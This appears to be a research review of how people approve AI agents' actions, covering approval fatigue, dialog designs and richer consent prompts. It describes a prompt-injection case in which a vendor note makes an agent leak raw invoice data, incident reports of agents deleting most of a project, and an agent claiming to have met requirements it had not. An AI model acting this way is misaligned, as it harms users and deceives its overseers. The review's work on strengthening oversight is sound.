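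Participants were also confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed the defect. Asking people whether they are sure is thus as poor a test of their approvals as asking whether they read carefully. Once Dissanayake and colleagues compared each person with themselves, eye movements didn't reliably separate the defects people fixed from those they missed. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

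Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents made no difference. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The share fixed also varied by task, from 8% to 75%.

Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and across the whole study it made no difference whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure, so the pattern may not hold up.

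There is better evidence that people improve when they learn what they missed. After the researchers showed participants how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks as often as before but recognised more of the defects. Practice with the tasks may have helped too. Someone who approves an agent's commands all day seldom gets such feedback, because a harmful approval may not cause visible trouble for weeks, if ever.

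### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, from people whom agents harmed or could have harmed. The researchers collected the reports from GitHub issues, social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database, and left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

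Failures of user review contributed to the incidents in 105 reports. Most often, in 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt contained too little information (some reports had both causes). One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among the reports that make clear whether the damage could be repaired, 40% describe at least some permanent loss.

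The reports can't provide a detection rate, because nobody posts about the times a prompt stopped an agent from deleting a folder, and nobody knows how many sessions went by without trouble. People who run agents without prompts may also run them more often and on riskier jobs. The two causes on the user's side leave out the case that matters most for approval fatigue, in which someone sees a clear prompt and allows the action anyway. Such cases surely exist, but people who wiped their own drives that way may be less willing to report it than people who can blame the tool.

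The agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions in 168 reports, and weak protections in the software around it were a factor in 218. Where the researchers could tell, users noticed the harm only later in one in ten cases.

### How the five predictions held up

| Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High approval rates | Confirmed for coding agents | 97% of Claude Code's prompts, against 84% for phone permissions |
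| Falling detection | Right about the direction, wrong about the level | 17% early in a session, about 5% after 50 prompts |
| Effects of layout and defaults | Untested | No agent study here changed only the work a refusal takes |
| Broad permission | Confirmed for developers | 62% had skipped the checks or silenced prompts for a shell command |
| More scrutiny of unusual requests | Likely | 39% of plans rejected, against 3% of single requests |

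In the two small studies, people refused 6% to 8% of safe requests and about half of unsafe ones. Phone users refused a larger share of all requests than these people did of safe ones. If agents mostly make sensible requests, the refusal rates in the two studies would produce approval rates in the nineties even if nobody were careless. This may explain the 97% approval rate, which was in line with expectations but comes from a single product.

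Only the tester experiment directly measured a decline in detection, and it lacks a false refusal rate. The prediction also required that false refusals not change, so the experiment arguably supports only half of it. The code reviews are compatible with a decline but don't establish one. In the eye-tracking study, detection rose once people had seen their mistakes, so repetition without feedback is probably what reduces it.

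About half of Claude Code's command-line users wrote a standing rule by hand, so developers will go to some trouble to avoid prompts. This suggests, as predicted, that people keep a default only while they find it bearable, but it doesn't show how they would behave if refusing were harder or easier.

The fourth prediction may hold only for people who face a lot of prompts. When Yan's participants could set standing rules, they mostly chose to keep being asked, but their simulated day had only 18 actions, and a developer can get through that many in a few minutes. Even among practitioners, 22.4% said in the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* that they refuse blanket permission.

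Nobody has tested the last prediction by showing people the same unsafe action once inside a plan and once as a bare command. The testers' failure to notice a dangerous command in the usual format fits the prediction, and so do developers' accounts of what makes them check more carefully. But plans may be rejected more often just because more of them are bad.

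## Which prompt designs keep people deciding instead of clicking?

Anthropic's testers could approve the dangerous command as easily as the harmless ones before it. Since at least 2007, researchers have been testing dialogs that take more attention or effort to approve.

Redesigning a dialog doesn't guarantee better choices. In *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, an online experiment with 733 people, redesigned warnings sometimes improved understanding and made people more motivated to take the safest action, but the experiment did not show that people responded differently to high and low risks.

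### Drawing attention to the key fact

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested what they call attractors, which draw people's eyes to the part of a dialog that matters most for the decision. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to review three games. The third game's site seemed to need a Microsoft plugin and showed what looked like a Windows installation dialog. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. Each of the 2,277 people who got that far saw one of 12 versions of the dialog.

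Some versions blocked the "install" option for a while but always let people cancel. In one, a yellow highlight moved from the "install" option to the publisher's name, and people could install after five seconds. Others made people swipe the mouse across the name or retype it without pasting. Of two milder versions, one printed the name in yellow on black, and the other added a small pop-up asking people to look at it.

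| Dialog | Refused the fake publisher | Refused the real publisher | Installed the fake and couldn't identify its publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 39% | 37% | 51% |
| Pop-up asking people to look | 45% | 32% | 46% |
| Yellow on black | 61% | 35% | 32% |
| Swipe across the name | 64% | 44% | 26% |
| Moving highlight and five-second delay | 69% | 40% | 15% |
| Retype the name | 68% | 40% | 8% |

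People who saw the plain dialog refused the fake publisher about as often as the real one, so d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was below 0.1. With the delay or the retyping, d′ was about 0.7. The pop-up helped much less, although it also took an extra click. An "Are you sure?" step that doesn't make people engage with the request may help just as little.

Retyping got people to read the name, but some of them installed the program anyway. Of the 31 who installed the fake after typing its name, 23 could later pick that name out of a list, compared with 9 of the 53 who installed it in the plain group. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the odd spelling often said their antivirus software would protect them. A developer who has to retype an agent's command will likewise have read it, but may still not know what it does.

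### Does the effect survive repetition?

In another experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people had five minutes to answer the same dialog as many times as they could. For about the first half, one line in the dialog showed only how many they had dismissed, and they could only answer "yes". Then the line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early for the same pay.

The first time the instruction appeared, 14% of people with the plain dialog pressed "no", compared with 15% with yellow on black, 58% with swiping, 59% with the delay and 74% with retyping. The yellow text had helped people spot the fake publisher on first sight, but it gave almost no advantage once they had seen it many times. About six in ten people in the plain and yellow groups never pressed "no".

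People dismiss a plain dialog faster, so these groups had seen more dialogs by the time the instruction appeared. To check whether this explained the gap, the researchers showed the instruction to two more groups after 22 dialogs, about as many as people saw with the blocking designs. The new groups did little or no better, at 13% with the plain dialog and about 20% with the yellow text.

The experiment had no group that saw only a few dialogs, so it could not measure how much attention had declined. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added such groups. Without any attractor, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. Some of the attractors also became less effective, but the two that made people interact with the changing text did not. Of the 2013 designs, swiping and retyping require this kind of interaction.

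This is good evidence that people keep paying attention better when they have to act on the text than when they only have to look at it, at least over a few minutes. It doesn't show what happens after months of use. The dialog was also unrelated to security, and people who found the blocking annoying had more reason to try "no" as soon as they could.

### Enforced delays

The five-second delay did well in the installer experiment but worse when the same team tested a permission request. The game asked either to store a harmless website cookie or to access every file on the computer.

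| Dialog | Refused access to all files | Refused the cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49% | 43% |
| Five-second delay | 73% | 64% |
| Ten-second delay | 81% | 76% |
| Retype the permission | 93% | 77% |

The delays made people refuse more requests of both kinds. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning may have had the same effect. With the ten-second delay, d′ was about 0.2, no better than with the plain dialog. People may have decided that a free game wasn't worth the wait, whatever it asked for.

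The groups with a delay had only 34 to 37 people each, so these figures are rough. Differences between the requests may also partly explain the different results. A misspelled company name is easy to see once someone looks at it, but a few more seconds may not help people judge what a game could do with access to all files.

Delays also add up with an agent. Five seconds on each of 200 prompts adds 17 minutes to a session, worth about $10 at the rate McDonald and Cranor used for working time. The person can also switch to another window during the wait. If the delay applied only to the four or so irreversible actions in a long session, the total wait would be about 20 seconds.

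### Typing the name of what will be deleted

GitHub asks people to type a repository's name before they delete it. The retyping experiments are the closest evidence here on how well this works, and they suggest that retyping works well for catching a wrong target. Someone who meant to delete a test database has a fair chance of noticing the mistake when the name they must type ends in "production".

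Typing also puts people off. In the permission experiment, 26 of 28 people who had to retype the permission refused access to all files, but 23 of 30 also refused the harmless cookie. Retyping took longer than any other design in both the permission and installer experiments. The extra effort matters less for deletions, because someone who wants to delete a repository will still do the typing.

Typing the target's name doesn't protect people when the target is right but the action is still a mistake. For example, an agent may ask to delete the folder the user had in mind, but that folder contains the only copy of last week's work. The user would type the correct name and lose the files. A prompt could instead make people type the fact most likely to surprise them, such as the number of files that have no backup. No experiment described here tested that.

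### Matching a number to confirm a login

Many companies ask employees to confirm a login on their phones after entering a password. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger these requests repeatedly until the employee approves one by accident or to make them stop. This is an MFA fatigue attack, named after multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, Weinert (2022), writing as Microsoft's director of identity security, reports that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If each request had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would get in 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This only illustrates why attackers send repeated requests, since people differ and someone who refused the first may well refuse the rest.

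With number matching, the login screen shows a two-digit number that the user must type into the phone app. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so an employee annoyed by repeated requests can't approve one just to make them stop, unless they guess the number. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, adds that each request has its own number, so sending more requests doesn't help the attacker.

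According to Weinert, number matching "eliminated" these attacks in Microsoft's studies of live customer environments when customers also turned on a feature that shows the app and location behind a login. Microsoft, which makes the product, published no figures in that post, and the effects of the two features can't be separated. The claim is still believable because the protection doesn't depend on the user's attention. But an attacker can get around it by persuading the employee to type a number sent in a separate message, so CISA recommends number matching only as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant login methods.

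Number matching would help less with approving an agent's actions than with approving logins. It works for logins because the employee can't see the number on the attacker's screen. An agent's user started the session and would see the number every time, so copying it would show only that someone was at the keyboard. Number matching might still stop an intruder who triggers a request from elsewhere, but it wouldn't help users notice that their own agent is about to do something harmful.

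### Dialogs that change and answers that have consequences

A dialog can also ask for facts about the context of a request that only the user knows, then use the answers to recommend or choose an action. Users often give false answers to get past such questions, so Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) proposed two remedies in *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*. Polymorphic dialogs keep changing the form of the answer and make users wait before giving it. Audited dialogs warn users that their answers will go to auditors, who can penalise them.

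*Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) reports tests of both in an email program. When someone clicked on a Word attachment, the program asked questions such as whether they knew the sender and whether the message mentioned a meeting they didn't remember. The options appeared in a random order, and the one that finally opened the file stayed inactive for a few seconds.

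Participants played an office worker with ten new emails. Two had attachments that the job required, and the other eight were suspicious. Each participant first used an ordinary version of the program and then the new one with a different set of emails. A separate group used a version with audits, which locked them out of their email for three minutes after the first dangerous attachment they opened and for six minutes after the second. Each later mistake locked them out for another six minutes and took a dollar from their pay.

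| | Changing dialogs | Changing dialogs with audits and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13 | 7 |
| Dangerous attachments opened with the ordinary program | 79% | 66% |
| Dangerous attachments opened with the new dialogs | 52% | 27% |
| Necessary attachments opened with the new dialogs | 96% | 100% |
| Average time with the ordinary program | 25 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Average time with the new dialogs | 20 minutes | 28 minutes |
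| Would recommend it to a friend (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 1.9 |

In both groups, people opened fewer dangerous attachments without refusing many more of the necessary ones, and neither version slowed them down. The effect seems to have grown during the session. People accepted dangerous attachments about as often as before until they had opened two or three, and much less often after that. Villamarín Salomón attributes this change to people having learned how much effort the new dialogs took. Those who faced penalties had also had a chance to learn the consequences of a mistake.

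The true effects are probably smaller than those measured. The study dropped people who had opened fewer than half of the dangerous attachments in the first round, because their behaviour was already safe. Some of those who remained had probably just had a bad round and would have done better in the next one whatever dialog they saw. The new version also always came second, after people had practised on ten emails. The stated reason for this order is that participants already knew the ordinary dialogs and could learn nothing new from them, but they may still have learned from the emails.

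The experiments also can't show which part of the program worked, since it combined questions, random order and a delay, and the second version added audits and penalties. The app store experiment gives better evidence on variation alone, as varied warnings prevented about two thirds of the decline over three weeks.

Some participants thought the penalties were unfair. They had trusted a message that seemed to come from a colleague, and the auditors' notice didn't convince them that someone could have forged it. An employer who punished developers for approving an agent's bad command would face the same complaint whenever the prompt had hidden what was wrong. Penalties might also lead people to refuse anything unfamiliar, though these seven participants still opened every necessary attachment.

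### Planted tests with feedback

An auditor can judge an answer reliably only if the right answer is known in advance, so Villamarín Salomón also tried sending people test emails. The program used a hidden, signed label to identify whether an attachment was safe to open. People received praise for rejecting dangerous attachments and accepting necessary ones, and earned 70 cents for every other correct decision. When they made a mistake, the program displayed an explanation. After this learning phase, they received praise and money less often.

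The twelve people who went through the training had opened 82% of dangerous attachments with the ordinary program. They opened 20% during the learning phase and 15% when the rewards became rarer. Seven of them came back after an average of 40 days of using their normal software and opened no dangerous attachments. In every phase, people accepted at least 98% of the necessary attachments, so they had become better at telling the two kinds apart, not just more suspicious. They also finished faster each time.

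This is the only result from the email experiments that covers more than one day, but it has some weaknesses. The rewards were still in place when the seven people returned, so the test shows that the habit lasted through a break, but not that it would last without rewards. They played the same role as before, and each set of emails contained the same types of danger. Six people who already did well with the ordinary program had dropped out of the study before the training, as in the other email experiments. Participants also knew they were in a study, and half the attachments were dangerous.

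Airports use a similar method, called threat image projection, with security screeners. Software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags, then shows screeners whether they caught the threat. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested ways to stop people missing rare targets in laboratory searches. Several failed, but short periods of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert later, when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

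Planted tests could help the reviewer in the earlier prevalence example. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, and the tool adds 100 harmless fakes that look unsafe. The reviewer can't tell the fakes from real requests, so about 10% of all requests now seem unsafe instead of 1%.

| | Without planted tests | With 100 planted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to answer | 1,000 | 1,100 |
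| Real unsafe requests refused (of 10) | 1 | 4.6 |
| Safe requests refused (of 990) | 0.5 | 18 |

The reviewer catches four to five times as many unsafe requests without any gain in skill, but has to answer 100 extra prompts and refuses about 17 more safe requests. Feedback could increase the benefit if it also taught the reviewer what unsafe requests look like. The benefit would shrink if people learned to recognise the fake requests.

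This design also has the most direct support from work with agents. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more silent defects once they had seen their earlier results, though they were checking finished code, not approving actions. Anthropic's experiment used the other half of the method, planting a fake command. A coding tool could plant fake commands in ordinary use and tell people afterwards what they had approved.

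### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Prompts can also ask people to commit to their own answer before they see what an AI recommends. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 people, compared three designs meant to make people think harder about an AI's advice. One asked for the person's own decision first, another made them wait for the advice, and the third showed it only on request. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing the advice with an explanation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more.

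A later test suggests that deciding before seeing an AI's answer may change how readily people agree with the AI more than how well they judge whether it is right. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They did not take longer.

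Neither experiment involved approving an agent's actions, and the method is hard to apply to permission prompts. A request to run a command already contains the agent's proposal, so the person would have to say what they expected before seeing the request. That would be tedious for 200 commands, since the point of an agent is that the user doesn't have to think of each one. The method is more practical for whole tasks. Before a large edit, a developer could list the files that should change, and the tool could flag any others the agent tried to modify.

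### Which effects last

In the table, "later" means after many repetitions or a break of several weeks. Planted tests are the only design with any supporting evidence here from work with an AI agent. The results for the other designs come from studies of installers, pop-ups, emails, logins and advice.

| Design | Effect at first | Effect later | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow-on-black text | Refusals of a fake publisher rose from 39% to 61% | Gone: 15% noticed a changed message, against 14% with a plain dialog | Almost none |
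| Extra pop-up asking people to look | Refusals rose from 39% to 45% | Not measured | One click |
| Moving highlight with a five-second delay | Refusals rose from 39% to 69%, but no clear gain for permissions | 59% noticed the change, after minutes of repetition | Five seconds, and more refusals of safe permissions |
| Swiping across the key fact | Refusals rose from 39% to 64% | 58% noticed the change | Three to four seconds, even with practice |
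| Retyping the key fact | Refusals rose from 39% to 68% | 74% noticed the change | The slowest design, and people refused most harmless cookies |
| Number matching | Microsoft reports that fatigue attacks stopped, without figures | No figures | Typing two digits |
| Changing dialogs with questions | Dangerous attachments opened fell from 79% to 52% | Not measured after the session | A mixed reception |
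| Audits and penalties | Fell from 66% to 27% | Not measured after the session | Lockouts, fines and resentment |
| Planted emails with feedback and rewards | Fell from 82% to 20% | 0% after about 40 days, with seven people and rewards still running | Someone has to write the tests and pay the rewards |
| Own judgement first | Less agreement with an AI's wrong advice | Not measured | Less agreement with right advice too, in one study |

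## Does a more informative prompt lead to better decisions?

Even people who read every word of a prompt can judge an action only by what the prompt contains. Some of the people who retyped the fake publisher's name still installed the program. Plainer wording might have helped them, as might facts that prompts usually leave out, such as where a file came from. Researchers have tested plainer wording mostly on privacy notices, and extra facts on people who oversee AI agents.

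### Plainer privacy notices

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested whether clearer notices change what people do. Ben-Shahar is the law professor who considers "opportunity to read" rules useless. A market research firm ran an online survey that asked about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Each respondent saw one of six versions of a privacy notice, or a blank screen.

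All six versions described the same alarming policy, which let the researchers sell the answers and pass them to insurance companies. They differed in how closely they followed the usual advice on clear notices, such as using informative titles, concrete examples, active language and a readable font.

Following the advice on making privacy notices clearer had little or no effect on how well respondents understood the notice, what rights they expected to have, or how much they were willing to share. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, people were pleased with the policy whether they saw the clear version or a blank screen. Ben-Shahar (2017) adds in his testimony to Congress, *The Failure of Transparency*, that people shared just as much when the notice was a small warning box modelled on a nutrition label. The box is similar to the short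 warning about the least expected terms that Ayres and Schwartz proposed for contracts.

The two researchers had expected this result and, to guard against suspicion, sent colleagues a draft of the paper before they had any data. They therefore could not have written the hypothesis to fit the results, but the study's design may still have happened to favour it.

Ben-Shahar attributes the result to people not reading the notice in any format. The flat comprehension scores fit this, but people can also read a text closely and learn nothing from it. In an experiment described by the University of Chicago Law School, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans excerpts from the privacy policies of Facebook and Google, some with older, vaguer wording and others with newer, explicit wording. The wording made no measurable difference, despite evidence that people had read the excerpts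 carefully. Many believed they had authorised practices they found highly intrusive, even if the text they saw was vague. Strahilevitz thinks that lay readers rely on their experience of what companies do, while lawyers look at the words.

Some people may also prefer not to know. In an experiment in Svirsky's *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, many people's choices showed that they valued privacy, but some of them avoided finding out whether they would lose it. Plainer wording won't help someone who would rather not read the notice.

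Ben-Shahar's conclusion that disclosure is entirely ineffective goes too far. Chrome's rewritten certificate warning improved understanding of one risk, although the new text alone hardly changed how many people turned back. Privacy notices are also weak evidence about approval prompts, because they interrupt something the person came to do and seldom affect how to do it. An agent's request is about the person's own task, and the facts missing from it may determine whether the person should approve.

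### How a permitted action can break the user's rule

Hossain and colleagues illustrate this with invoices. A user asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. The work then goes wrong in three steps:

1. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains an attacker's instructions.
2. Following them, it copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
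3. It asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Someone who checks all of this and approves the request will still send the auditor what they had ruled out sending. The researchers call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, the request itself shows what is wrong.

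A complete log of the agent's steps would reveal the problem, but the user would have to find the relevant entries and connect them. The researchers therefore designed an interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that quotes the user's original instruction and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. Above the buttons is a statement that begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The user can open the log entries behind this statement. The interface doesn't label the request as a violation, so the user has to compare the statement with the instruction.

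The ledger doesn't rely on the agent's description of its own work. Separate software records each action and tracks which data went into each file. When the agent writes a file, the software assumes that everything the agent read as input may have ended up in it:

ancestry of the new file ⊇ ancestry of input 1 ∪ ancestry of input 2 ∪ …

Here ⊇ means "includes at least" and ∪ combines the lists. The rule is cautious because it doesn't check what the agent copied. Even a correct file of totals would descend from the raw invoice rows, because the agent has to add them up. In a case like this, the user may need to open the log entry to see whether the agent copied the rows or only summed them.

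### Four prompts with increasing information

The 20 volunteers described earlier, who saw a conventional prompt, were one of four equal groups. A second group also saw each action's arguments, the details the agent passes to a tool, such as the file and the recipient. A third group saw the arguments, the user's instruction and a full chronological log. The fourth used the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log. Each group answered 120 unsafe and 120 safe requests.

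| | Conventional prompt | Exact arguments | Instruction and full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Safe requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions right | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| d′, from the pooled answers | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

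Approvals of safe requests also fell slightly, so some of the improvement came from people refusing more of everything. But the rise in d′ suggests that they also got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The ledger group refused 76% of unsafe requests and 14% of safe ones. To refuse as many unsafe requests, a reviewer with the conventional group's skill would have had to refuse about 29% of safe ones.

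The final gain, from the log to the ledger, is statistically uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The median decision was about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log.

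The two earlier steps lowered unsafe approvals by 11.7 and 10.8 points, not much more than the final step's 8.3. Because each group was so small, those two estimates are probably uncertain too, though the paper gives no intervals for them. The total drop of 31 points is much less likely to be due to chance.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the user's instruction from that of the log, because the third group got both. Including the instruction probably matters less in practice than it did here. The volunteers judged requests on behalf of an imaginary user, and the two simpler prompts didn't tell them what that user had forbidden. A real user gave the instruction and may remember it, although someone running several agents at once might not.

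The ledger's advantage over the log also varied with the type of violation. In the longest workflows (12 steps), people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. These groups are small and overlap, so the comparison only suggests where the design might fail.

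### When the displayed facts are wrong

The volunteers' results depend on the ledger's statements being correct. In a separate test of 120 violations, the monitoring software caught 107, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 safe actions. It caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations when the record was complete, but only 51 when parts were missing. A user who trusts the ledger has little reason to suspect the violations it misses.

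The same software can also block actions itself. With blocking on, one agent did something forbidden in 5.0% of simulated attack runs, down from 43.3%, and completed 83.3% of harmless tasks, down from 86.7%. The researchers suggest letting the software decide clear cases and asking people about cases where evidence is missing. They also recommend testing whether people notice when a consequence statement is wrong.

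*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows why that test is needed. The researchers studied how well people could check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser to do tasks and lists its steps for the user. They ran three rounds, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first round, participants used the existing display, a long list of steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

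The second round compared three shorter displays of finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list also took the longest, almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the other two. Each display came with its own tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

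People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this impression, because it can show that the agent went to the right websites in a sensible order without showing that it misread one of them.

For the third round, the researchers combined the requirements list with the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 correctly (72.9%) with the old display and 37 of 48 (77.1%) with the new one.

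The published averages also let readers work out which mistakes people made. With either display, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. The new display stopped them from rejecting correct answers, which they had done twice with the old one, but it didn't help them catch more wrong answers.

The new display did raise confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer, from an average of 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. With so few cases, the size of this effect is very uncertain. A plausible cause is the green check mark beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met. The researchers deliberately based these marks on the agent's account, so false claims got them too. Participants could look things up in a browser during the test, which may have narrowed the gap in accuracy between the displays.

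In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the other prompts. The ledger takes its facts from an independent record, but the volunteers also never saw a false ledger. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a clear display may make people more confident whether or not its content is true, and that confidence is justified only when the content is reliable.

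### What people miss while they watch an agent

Even accurate information about an agent's actions can distract people from other things they need to see. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent, OpenAI's Operator, on the other eight by watching recordings of it. One panel showed the agent's plan in text and another showed its actions. Participants approved by letting the recording play and refused by skipping the rest.

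People who were supervising avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 sites, equally often on four and less often on two. The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows that this count includes the four ties.

Operator may account for much of this result. When it worked alone, it avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. On those 11, a supervisor probably only had to let the recording play. The five sites where Operator stopped are a better test of the person's judgement. On those sites, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. The supervisors' rate ranged from 25% on a site that made registration look compulsory to 82% on one with a confusingly worded checkbox. Only about 11 people supervised each task.

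The gain came partly from caution. People often stopped a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting the terms without scrolling through them. Since every site contained a manipulation, stopping always counted as a success, and the study couldn't measure how often people would have stopped a harmless task.

Meanwhile, supervisors noticed less of what was on the page. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had picked. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, then went back to the site and decided they might be too small.

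Eight people also described switching their attention between the two panels and often missing actions, and 13 said they had to guess why Operator had chosen something. The display showed what Operator was doing but not its reasons or the options it had passed over. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study asked for similar information, including which sources the agent had skipped and what it had failed to find.

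### Is the extra effort worth it?

The best-supported additions to a prompt are the exact details of the action, the user's own restrictions and the earlier steps that affect whether the action breaks those restrictions. An independent record is safer to rely on than the agent's account of its own work. Plainer wording alone did little to improve privacy notices, and a tidier display of the agent's claims mainly made people more confident.

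The median decision also took about twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, and scores on a workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 43.0. At the $35.86 an hour that McDonald and Cranor used to value working time, the extra 17 seconds cost about 17 cents per request. With the ledger, people refused about 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests.

If one request in 100 is unsafe, a reviewer using the ledger would have to answer about 324 requests to stop one more unsafe action, at a cost of about $55. They would also refuse about 19 more safe requests. If only one in 10,000 is unsafe, the cost rises to about $5,460.

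These figures are probably optimistic, because they hold only if people keep reading as carefully as the volunteers did for 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Over 200 prompts, the ledger would add 56 minutes to a session, and few people would put up with that. If it appeared only for the four or so irreversible actions in a long session, it would add just over a minute.

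## Does asking less often protect people better?

People can afford to study a detailed prompt only if they see a few of them in a session. Something else then has to decide the other requests, such as a rule that the person wrote beforehand or a model that reviews the agent's actions. How well this protects people depends on both parts:

share of unsafe actions stopped = (share sent to the person × the person's detection rate) + (share decided without asking × the detection rate of whatever decides)

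Asking less often helps if people catch more of the unsafe requests they still see, or if whatever replaces the other prompts catches more unsafe requests than people would have. A gain in one of these can hide a loss in the other.

### Drug alerts ranked by severity

Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents existed. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software shows an alert if the drug interacts badly with the patient's other medicines. Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals with such systems, only one of which ranked its alerts by severity. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 34% at the other.

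Two hospitals differ in more than their software, so the ranking may not explain the whole gap. If the system didn't let clinicians override the most severe alerts, the rate would be exactly 100% regardless of how much attention they paid.

Doctors don't always comply with alerts labeled "very severe." *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that software at a large teaching hospital produced 38,409 very severe alerts between 2019 and 2021, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Many alerts were false alarms, partly because the software didn't account for facts about the individual patient. One pair of blood thinners accounted for almost half of all the alerts.

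Most of those overrides were probably sound, since pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the ones they reviewed. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified acting before the patient's next regular visit, so a doctor who judged every alert correctly would not have acted right away on about 91% of them. A ranking can therefore direct attention only if the items ranked highest usually need it. If a coding tool marked half of its routine commands as high risk, developers would soon have good reason to ignore the mark.

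### Predicting what a person would answer

Software could also learn a person's preferences and answer for them, as Wijesekera and colleagues proposed for phones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 2025) tried to predict people's answers to an agent's requests for their data. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding whether it could share particular data with particular tools. For each item, people could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always.

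The prediction system gave a language model each person's earlier answers, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. It also used the answers of people who had responded in similar ways. It predicted 85.1% of answers correctly.

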